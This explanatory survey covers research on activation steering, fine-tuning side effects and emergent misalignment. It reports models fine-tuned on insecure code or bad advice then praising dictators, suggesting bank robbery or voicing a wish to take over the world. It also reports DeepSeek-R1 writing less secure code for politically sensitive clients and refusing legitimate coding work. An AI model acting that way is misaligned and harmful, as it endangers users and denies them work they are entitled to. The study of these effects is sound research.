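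Earlier researchers would rarely have noticed this, because only two of the 12 methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed included tests of closely related behaviour. None included tests of whether that behaviour survived unusual or hostile prompts. To run an equivalent test on a model steered on the minimum wage, researchers would ask it about rent control in a role-play or a long essay as well as in a plain question. Nobody seems to have run such a test on political steering.

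### Chatbots may be harder to steer precisely than base models

Steering can affect a model that has only been pretrained quite differently from one that has also been fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the two on social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. This difference did not show up in overall scores.

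For example, suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 40 fair ones and 20 irrelevant ones. Stereotypes make up half of the relevant answers. If steering turns the irrelevant answers into fair ones, that share falls to 40%, although the model still gives 40 stereotyped answers. A developer who saw only the share would conclude that steering had reduced stereotyping.

The paper's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. Consistent with this, *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports that training on human rankings seems to make a model associate different social biases more closely, perhaps because it learns to refuse all such subjects. If so, steering on gender would be more likely to affect how the model handles age in a chatbot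 than in a base model. The public mostly uses chatbots, so results from base models may make steering look more precise than it would be in a product.

### Reducing political bias across languages

Some researchers have used steering to bring a model's political answers closer to the centre. The usual measure is the Political Compass, which scores agreement with 62 statements on economic and social axes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this test in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement, and reports that steering could shift models' positions in several languages.

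In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) built directions from pairs of opposing political statements in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They compared a single-layer direction with a weighted average of directions from five layers. In English, the average reduced measured social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%, while the single-layer direction reduced economic bias by up to 30%. In Urdu, a Mistral model's economic score went from 2.5 to 0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5.

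Nadeem and colleagues draw part of their evidence from counting words. On the economic axis, "inequality" and "redistribute" count as left-leaning, while "free market" and "competition" count as right-leaning. The score is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. "Talk of inequality is an excuse for attacking the free market" scores zero because it contains one term from each list. They acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtler slant, and they also used a classifier to judge whether replies agreed with the statements.

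To check for side effects, they scored the quality of the text. A reply lost points if it had fewer than 10 or more than 200 words, repeated itself too much or contained no grammatical sentence. Quality mostly held up, except on economic prompts in Punjabi. They noticed some entanglement between the social and economic axes. They didn't test whether the steered models still answered factual questions correctly.

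Measuring text quality can't replace such a test. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that makes models judge an argument by its logical form rather than its content. At moderate strengths, the models' text stayed largely fluent. But scores on factual knowledge dropped sharply as the steering suppressed content, while scores on formal logic often held up better. Political steering has a different aim and might damage knowledge less, but a fluency score would not reveal any damage.

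A follow-up study tried to make the correction consistent across languages. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, evaluated political answers in 33 languages. They then rotated each language's activations to line up with those for English, so that one direction could serve all the languages. The strength also varies from token to token:

strength = maximum × (1 − u)

u is the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 when it is sure to 1 when every token is equally likely. If u is 0.2, the program applies 80% of the maximum. Nadeem and colleagues assume that a confident answer is more likely to need correcting. But models are also confident about many facts, and the rule would push hardest on those tokens too. This may do little harm, because a confident prediction is harder to overturn, but their tests don't show whether it does.

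After steering, the models' answers in most languages were close to neutral and differed less from one language to another. The experiments used two models with about 7 billion weights. The researchers again measured side effects only through automatic scores for text quality. They warn that aligning everything to English may carry English-language political assumptions into other languages.

The political test itself adds uncertainty. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that a model's position can shift with the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answer key. The economic axis is especially noisy because it is based on only 18 questions. A score near zero after steering is therefore weaker evidence of neutrality if it comes from a single version of the test. The same paper found that assigning a model a political role can change how it performs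 in sensitive classification tasks. Neither study by Nadeem and colleagues tested for such effects.

### Steering only some inputs

The most direct remedy for a push that affects every sentence is to apply it only when a classifier detects the subject:

h ← h + c αv

The switch c is 1 when the classifier flags the input and 0 otherwise. Siu and colleagues compared this conditional steering with steering without the switch or their safeguard against large changes to ordinary answers. When they steered models to comply with harmful requests, the switch preserved the full effect in all three models and considerably reduced the side effects.

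Conditional steering did badly at reducing bias. Siu and colleagues think the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts they had used to set the switch that turns steering on, so it came on too often. Even a well-set switch doesn't prevent side effects on the inputs it flags. When they used conditional steering to stop Llama from contradicting its documents, the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

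Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, measured how often such classifiers make mistakes. They used them to steer Llama-2-chat-7B towards caution only on suspicious requests. A probe on the model's own activations needed almost no extra computation. It flagged 67% of the requests in their safety test, but also 20% of the ordinary questions in MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation. Llama Guard 2, a separate model, flagged 70% of the safety test and none of the ordinary questions, but roughly doubled the number of weights the system needed. Some requests in the safety test were not clearly harmful, so a good classifier would not flag all of them. With either classifier, steering only the flagged requests made the model slightly less resistant to attacks but much more helpful than steering every request.

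If the minimum-wage developer's probe were wrong as often, it would push one in five ordinary answers towards job losses. A separate classifier might be wrong less often, though closely related subjects would still be hard to tell apart.

### Training the model to tolerate the push

Because classifiers make mistakes, Stickland and colleagues also tried to make those mistakes less harmful. Before steering, they trained the model with LoRA on ordinary questions while adding randomly chosen steering directions to its activations. The training minimised the divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities and the original model's:

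average of KL(p_steered ‖ p_original), over directions and ordinary questions

The model thus learns to answer ordinary questions as before, even with a steering direction added. This training could have cancelled the steering on every prompt, but the steering still worked on jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the difference between jailbreaks and the ordinary questions used in training.

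The special training prevented most of the loss of helpfulness caused by moderate steering. The unsteered model scored 6.53 for helpfulness on MT-Bench. Moderate steering lowered the score to 6.05 without the training and 6.43 with it. Stronger steering lowered it to 4.67 without the training and 5.17 with it, so most of the loss remained. The benefit of stronger steering was also modest: it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 20.3% to 17.6%, with or without the training.

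Stickland and colleagues got better results by adding ordinary safety training. They report that this combination blocked 44% of the jailbreaks that had worked on the original model. In their main results, however, the jailbreak success rate fell by a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%, with a helpfulness score of 6.30. A cautious system prompt lowered the success rate further, to 11.6%, but made the model refuse so many harmless requests that helpfulness fell to 3.54. Steering was much more precise than the system prompt here, unlike in Anthropic's comparison.

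One round of this training can serve several directions. Stickland and colleagues steered the model they had trained for safety away from agreeing with answers that users suggested. It agreed less often and was more accurate than the original model under the same steering. A developer could therefore train once and add a direction for the minimum wage later. But if the training included many questions about wages, the model might learn to ignore steering on the subject the developer wanted to change, and if it included none about rent control, it might not protect those answers from the steering.

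### Turning a direction into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the direction to decide which parts of the model to change. Their method considers every attention head and every feed-forward neuron separately. For each one, it calculates g, the cosine of the angle between the steering direction and that part's average output. A large positive g means that the part already pushes the model in the desired direction, and a negative g means that it pushes the other way. The size of the edit is

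λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − τ, 0) / s

where the developer chooses the threshold τ and the scale s. With τ = 0.2 and s = 0.3, a part with g = 0.15 stays as it is. A part with g = 0.5 gets an edit of size 1, which strengthens its contribution, and one with g = −0.35 gets an edit of −0.5, which weakens it.

The edit to a part's weights W is a matrix of rank one, as in ROME:

ΔW = λ v kᵀ

Here v is the steering direction and k is Wᵀv, both scaled to length one. For an input h, the edit shifts the output by λ(k · h) along v. Steering adds the same shift for every input, but this shift is large only when the part's output already has a large component along v, positive or negative. If that component is zero for a sentence about soup, the edit doesn't change the part's output.

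Sun and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of steering, holding performance on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions equal. On average, it beat the best of them by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests under attack, by 9.8% at preferring true answers and by 12.2% at shortening a model's reasoning. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mainly to a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to neurons in many layers. The edited model also runs at normal speed because it needs no extra program to change its activations.

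These gains don't yet show that the method would suit political answers. The three main experiments measured general ability but not whether opinions on related issues changed, and the researchers chose the settings that did best on the target behaviour. The method also doesn't correct the direction it is given. If a direction for the minimum wage already contains some opposition to rent control, the edits will also strengthen that opposition in the parts of the model that express it. The edits apply to every user until the developer restores the old weights, whereas a developer can turn steering down or off for a single conversation.

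## Training a model on a narrow set of answers

A developer can fine-tune a model using only example questions and answers, without choosing a direction or a layer. If the examples are about the minimum wage, they show the model how to answer on that topic, but not which of its other answers should stay the same.

### What the examples leave open

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 200 answers asserting that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs. The chatbot could learn to give this answer whenever the minimum wage comes up, to oppose government intervention in general, or to write as a conservative economist would. All three fit the examples equally well, so the outcome depends on which change training reaches most easily.

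The earlier formula for political answers, bᵢs + uᵢ, shows why the broad change can be the easy one. Here s is a left-right score that all issues share, and uᵢ belongs to issue i alone. In a linear model like this, training in small steps finds the solution that changes s and the u's least, measured by the sum of their squares. If the developer trains on n issues, each with strength b, and wants every answer to move by one point, the shared score changes by

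Δs = nb / (1 + nb²)

With b = 0.8 and one issue, Δs is 0.49. An answer on rent control with a strength of 0.7 moves by 0.34, although the training didn't include that issue. With ten economic issues, Δs is 1.08 and the rent answer moves by 0.76. Δs is larger because a change to s helps with all ten issues, while a change to any one u helps with only one. Real networks aren't linear, but the formula suggests that training on economics in general will spread further than training on wages alone.

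### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes produced text praising dictators, recommending crimes or stating a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

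Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more informative control, in which the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. An assistant that supplies flawed code to a teacher is helpful, whereas one that slips it into a customer's program is malicious or careless.

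The often-quoted misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate better indicates how widely the behaviour spread.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so a reviewer who removes only the obvious errors could leave the more harmful examples in place.

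Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model's own answers instead of supplying answers to imitate. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for the broader behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and counted a model as affected only if the insecure version scored significantly worse. They did this twice. Two models met the standard both times, and three more met it once. One of the two was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it, the secure version wrote that it would end the friendship, and the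 insecure version described hunting the person down with a gun.

### Harmless examples with a hidden pattern

Harmless training examples can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The old names fit both the narrow rule "use these names" and the broader rule "write as people did when these names were current".

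*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test for this shift with 81 prompts, such as "What year is it right now?" and a question about where to go when seriously ill. Answers that mention telegraphs or Queen Victoria would reveal the older viewpoint. A developer who had changed only bird names would have little reason to ask such questions.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to state unpopular preferences in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions, while models trained on popular preferences did not. The examples contained nothing malicious, but people may associate contrarian taste with other contrary behaviour.

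*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports training models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly a model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave the wrong answers but still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones on multiple-choice questions. Models believed a false fact more deeply, and were less misaligned, when the fact was presented within a coherent story than when they were instructed to assert it.

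According to the paper, the misalignment comes from the conflict between what the model states and what it still treats as true. If so, a developer who trains a chatbot to say that the minimum wage eliminates many jobs, without changing how it assesses the evidence, might make it less honest in general. But the experiments used questions with settled answers, and a model may hold weaker views on disputed questions.

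### Economics lessons that changed other opinions

The published experiment closest to the minimum-wage example is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026). They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

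Training the model on right-leaning answers about economics moved its answers to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and even on holidays and food. Left-leaning training answers moved them to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the training had not shifted the model's answers indiscriminately. Training on balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so a developer can't assume that balanced examples will leave a model's politics unchanged.

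Some answers became extreme after training. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" An AI judge found extreme content in none of the original model's answers, 28% of those from the model trained on right-leaning economics, and 51% of those from a model trained on the musical tastes of an imagined conservative, working-class American. Both trained models scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test.

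Ordinary business data had similar effects. Training on 62 practical finance questions produced about three quarters of the average shift from the academic economics sets. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a consultant concerned with systemic discrimination, produced a shift 90% as large as training on left-leaning economics did.

Graham and colleagues compared training a model on a set of examples with putting five of those examples in a prompt. On economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that training did, but on other subjects it usually produced much less. A developer with a few good examples may therefore get a more precise change by putting them in the prompt than by training on them.

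The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. An AI judge scored most of the answers, although a multiple-choice test without a judge showed the same pattern. On average, Gemma-3 12B shifted about half as much as GPT-4.1 for left-leaning economics and a fifth as much for right-leaning economics. On a benchmark built from opinion surveys, the partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

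Part of the effect may also come from the words "left" and "right" rather than from political ideas. The right-trained models preferred to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise, and the left-trained ones preferred the opposite.

A similar experiment found no such set of political views. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained to favour "coastal" teams and the other "southern" ones. They were expected to become liberal and conservative respectively, but they did not, and their ratings were similar on most of the nine political questions fixed in advance. Sports loyalties may be too weakly tied to politics to shift a model in either direction, but as a side effect of the training, both versions occasionally gave radical answers.

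Graham and colleagues also tested the effect of tone, using 100 answers about food safety. One set was scientifically accurate, so a developer who checked only the facts would have approved it, but it was written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After training on this set, the model's score for correcting users who described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on pseudoscience lowered the score to 0.10.

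### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case in a released model. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave 50 programming tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It described who the code was for in the system prompt, using 121 variants that combined organisations with places or groups, some of them politically sensitive in China. The company sent every combination of task and prompt five times, 30,250 requests in total, and used an AI judge to rate the security of the code.

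When the prompt contained no such details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each variant. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike compared 120 variants with the baseline. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The company reports significant effects for several other modifiers, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, but it doesn't describe the statistical test. The judge agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers checked.

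The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive and then a detailed plan for the program, but the model still refused. CrowdStrike ran the open model without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

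CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code. It conjectures that training to follow Chinese political rules taught the model to associate these groups with something negative, and that this association affected the code it wrote, as a form of emergent misalignment. Testing this would require comparing versions of the model with and without the political training. Alternatively, the model might write worse code whenever a prompt mentions an unusual or contentious client. CrowdStrike's prompts also included the Islamic State, which is contentious everywhere, so comparing the results for that group would help distinguish the two explanations. The model's weights are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

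### Character as a direction

Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can make it suggest robbing a bank. One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker from their original training text, and fine-tuning makes them more likely to imitate one who would give the new answers. The model would then imitate that speaker on questions outside the fine-tuning set too.

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues looked for character traits as directions, or vectors, in a model's activations. To find the vector for malice, they prompted the model to act as an evil assistant and then as a kind one, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They found vectors for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and hallucination (making things up) in a similar way. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activations along these vectors,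 and the shift partly accounted for the models' broader behaviour afterwards.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and when 75% were bad for code.

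These directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining can often steer the finished chatbot, though early vectors for evil had little effect on one of the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of such directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

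Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to one general evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's activations before fine-tuning lay from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This relationship looks stronger than it would for single prompts because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model.

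When the original models were instead told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, although one model had a correlation of −0.66 and another +0.69. Still, a general change of character should not usually depend on whether a question resembles the training data.

The directions also differed between datasets. In one model, the misalignment direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Blocking one misalignment direction may therefore make another kind of misalignment worse.

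Persona vectors also didn't distinguish the instruction to assert a false fact from the coherent story in *Knowingly Wrong*, although one caused more misalignment than the other. The character explanation seems right for part of what happens, particularly with bad advice, but it doesn't account for where the change stops.

### Supplying the trait during training

If training strengthens an unwanted trait, a developer can subtract the trait's vector while the model is answering. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training examples would raise the reading on a trait by five units, and steering already supplies those five units, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the reading returns to normal when the steering stops.

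A follow-up experiment compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning new facts can also teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training, called preventative steering, reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%. It hardly changed general knowledge, measured with MMLU.

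In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured whether models still refuse harmful requests, which MMLU doesn't test. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering against hallucination lowered compliance with harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score was still 77.3%. Steering affected refusals more than it affected hallucination, its target. It may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning, which seemed to have weakened refusals considerably.

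This side effect happened to be welcome. When Tang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B against sycophancy, its compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test and fell on another. They ran each setting once, so small differences like these may be noise. They also steered only one layer, rather than all of them as in the follow-up experiment, which may be why they suppressed less hallucination.

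### Naming the trait in the training prompt

In inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues put a sentence that asks for the unwanted trait before each training example, then leave it out when people use the model. The method needs no access to activations. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

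Their proposed explanation is that the sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Training pushes a token's score, before it is converted to a probability, in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that token. If the sentence raises P from 0.01 to 0.6, 1 − P falls from 0.99 to 0.4. This may also explain why mentioning a security course protected the models trained on insecure code, since the request already gave a reason for the flaws.

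Training models with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. A sentence of similar form that didn't mention the flaws did not have this benefit.

However, a prompt can still bring out the trait after training. Tan and colleagues elicited misalignment with "You write insecure code", a prompt they had not used in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the trait they target, perhaps because the original model refuses to act that way. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the method removed almost all of an unwanted brevity while keeping nearly all of a wanted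 playfulness, but in some cases it pushed a trait below its normal level.

The minimum-wage developer would have trouble choosing the sentence. "You hold conservative views on every issue" might prevent the shift on rent control and abortion. But it would also make the desired wage answer more probable during training, so the model might not learn to give that answer when the sentence is absent. A similar problem occurred in one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, where inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn less well to write in capital letters. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a single political position.

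### Mixing in other examples

A more familiar remedy is to include examples of behaviour that should stay the same. In the linear model, suppose the developer trains on ten economic issues and adds ten other political issues with their old answers, each with a strength of 0.7. The change in the shared score falls from 1.08 to 0.65, and an issue in neither group moves by 0.46 instead of 0.76. The added examples therefore partly protect questions the developer didn't include.

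Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of general assistant examples, which were not chosen to protect political opinions. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and was still significantly changed in all ten political and social categories outside economics, compared with two for the right-trained model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

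*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* proposes blocking the shared route directly. The method fine-tunes a model on six topics in turn, finds the neurons that change on all of them, and freezes those neurons in later training. In the linear model, this corresponds to holding s fixed so that only the issue's own u can change.

Developers can also retrain a model after it becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment from their insecure-code model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A few good examples may therefore change a model's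 current behavior without making the change last.

### Training that stayed narrow

Many of these experiments include fine-tuning whose effects did not spread, and the comparisons suggest that the content of the examples matters most clearly. Training on secure code, correct advice or popular tastes did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on flawed code with an innocent purpose.

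Format also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another form, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This helps reconcile seemingly conflicting results. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports misalignment in all four of its models after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In earlier work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, a single model, Qwen3-32B, gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training but never after training on insecure code.

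The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the new skill without significant misalignment. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, the size of each training step, to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

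The minimum-wage developer would face less favourable conditions than someone teaching a model to write code. The examples would be answers to ordinary questions, much like those users ask about rent control or trade unions, and a large model might already associate the new answer with a political type. The developer could limit the training to one issue, include questions on neighbouring issues with their old answers, and stop as soon as the new answer was reliable. Related experiments give some support to each step, but nobody appears to have tested them together on a single political answer.

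## Whether side effects can be predicted

Before changing a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, a developer would like to know whether and how the change will affect its answer on rent control. A prediction could cover which other answers will change, how far, or in which direction. A method can predict one of these well without predicting the others. For example, it might correctly predict that the answer on rent control will change, but not whether the chatbot will become more or less favourable to rent control.

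Predictions also differ in strength. Most research offers forecasts, which are useful if they are right more often than a simple guess. A guarantee is stronger because it sets an upper limit on the chance that a particular answer will change, and a single clear violation shows that something is wrong with it.

### Sixty-seven behaviours, steered one at a time

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers 67 behaviours, such as using analogies, asking clarifying questions and refusing borderline requests. The researchers made a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

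They steered with each of these directions at five strengths on 96 prompts, and sampled four answers at each strength. Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt p, they fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope is the change in behaviour j per unit of steering towards behaviour i. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in a matrix of effects:

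M_ij = (1/96) Σ slope_ijp, summed over the prompts p

The total change in behaviour j is the average slope, M_ij, times the width of the range of strengths. If the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and M_ij is 10, behaviour j changes by 0.4 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards explaining policies clearly raised its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points. In a small control test, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points.

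Steering also tended to make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more examples and explanation. This one pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix, so a developer who knows that a direction makes answers more elaborate can guess many of its other effects. But for about half of the side effects, the pattern accounted for less than half of the effect's size.

### Why similar directions are not enough

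Developers sometimes check a steering direction by computing its cosine similarity to the direction for a behaviour they want to protect. In this study, the similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the calculation. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so a developer would have had to measure the effects to choose it.

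One reason is that side effects can run in opposite directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. With invented numbers, the effects might look like this:

| Steered towards | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1 | +0.4 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | −0.3 | +1 |

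The cosine between the two directions is the same in either order. Any rule that predicts side effects from the cosine alone must therefore make the same prediction for +0.4 and −0.3, so it gets at least one of the signs wrong. The same is true of every symmetric measure.

In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. A symmetric measure predicts the same sign for both directions, so it gets one wrong in each of these pairs. This explains only part of the poor result, because a symmetric measure with no other errors would still predict the correct sign for about 87% to 91% of the effects.

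The check also failed for refusal, the behavior developers would most want it to predict. Similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is not evidence that steering will leave a model's refusals unchanged.

### A forecast from unsteered answers

The study's own forecasting method needs no steered answers. The researchers collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded the activations at two layers, the one where steering would take place and another four or five layers later. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They also trained a probe r_j for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the later activations. The forecast is

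forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

where v_i is the steering direction. W v_i estimates what the push will look like at the later layer, and the product measures how much it resembles behaviour j.

The predicted effect of steering one trait on a second can differ from the predicted effect of steering the second on the first. Suppose W leaves everything unchanged. Thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.3), while disclosing uncertainty has the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.4, 1). Steering towards thoroughness should then change disclosed uncertainty by (1, 0) · (0.4, 1) = 0.4, and steering towards disclosing uncertainty should change thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.3) = −0.3. Both match the table. The cosine between the two steering directions is zero, which would suggest no effect either way.

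The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects it had not used. They flagged the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, and the method predicted the sign correctly for 68% to 78% of these, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign was correct 50% to 58% of the time. Simple cosine similarity did almost as well as the method, predicting the sign correctly for 66% to 75% of the effects it flagged, and the difference could be due to chance.

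The new method's advantage was clearer when ranking effects from most negative to most positive. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The method also works for behaviours that have a probe but no reliable steering direction.

The predictions missed most of the large effects. The flagged tenth contained 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with the 10% expected from flagging at random. When the predictions did catch a large effect, they got its sign right at least 90% of the time. A flag is therefore a good reason to test a behaviour, but unflagged behaviours are still worth testing.

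How far a behaviour moved depended mainly on the behaviour itself, because some move easily whatever the developer steers. A list of the behaviours that had moved most under other steering directions identified large effects better than the forecast did. Of the top five behaviours on that list, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's top five. But making the list requires steering the model many times.

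All three models are small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the scores come from an AI judge. When a human rated 15 of the behaviours, the judge's ranking matched the human's closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four. None of the 67 behaviours is a political position. Other researchers have trained probes for political leaning, so a developer could try the method on rent control, but nobody appears to have done so.

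### Which facts an edit will disturb

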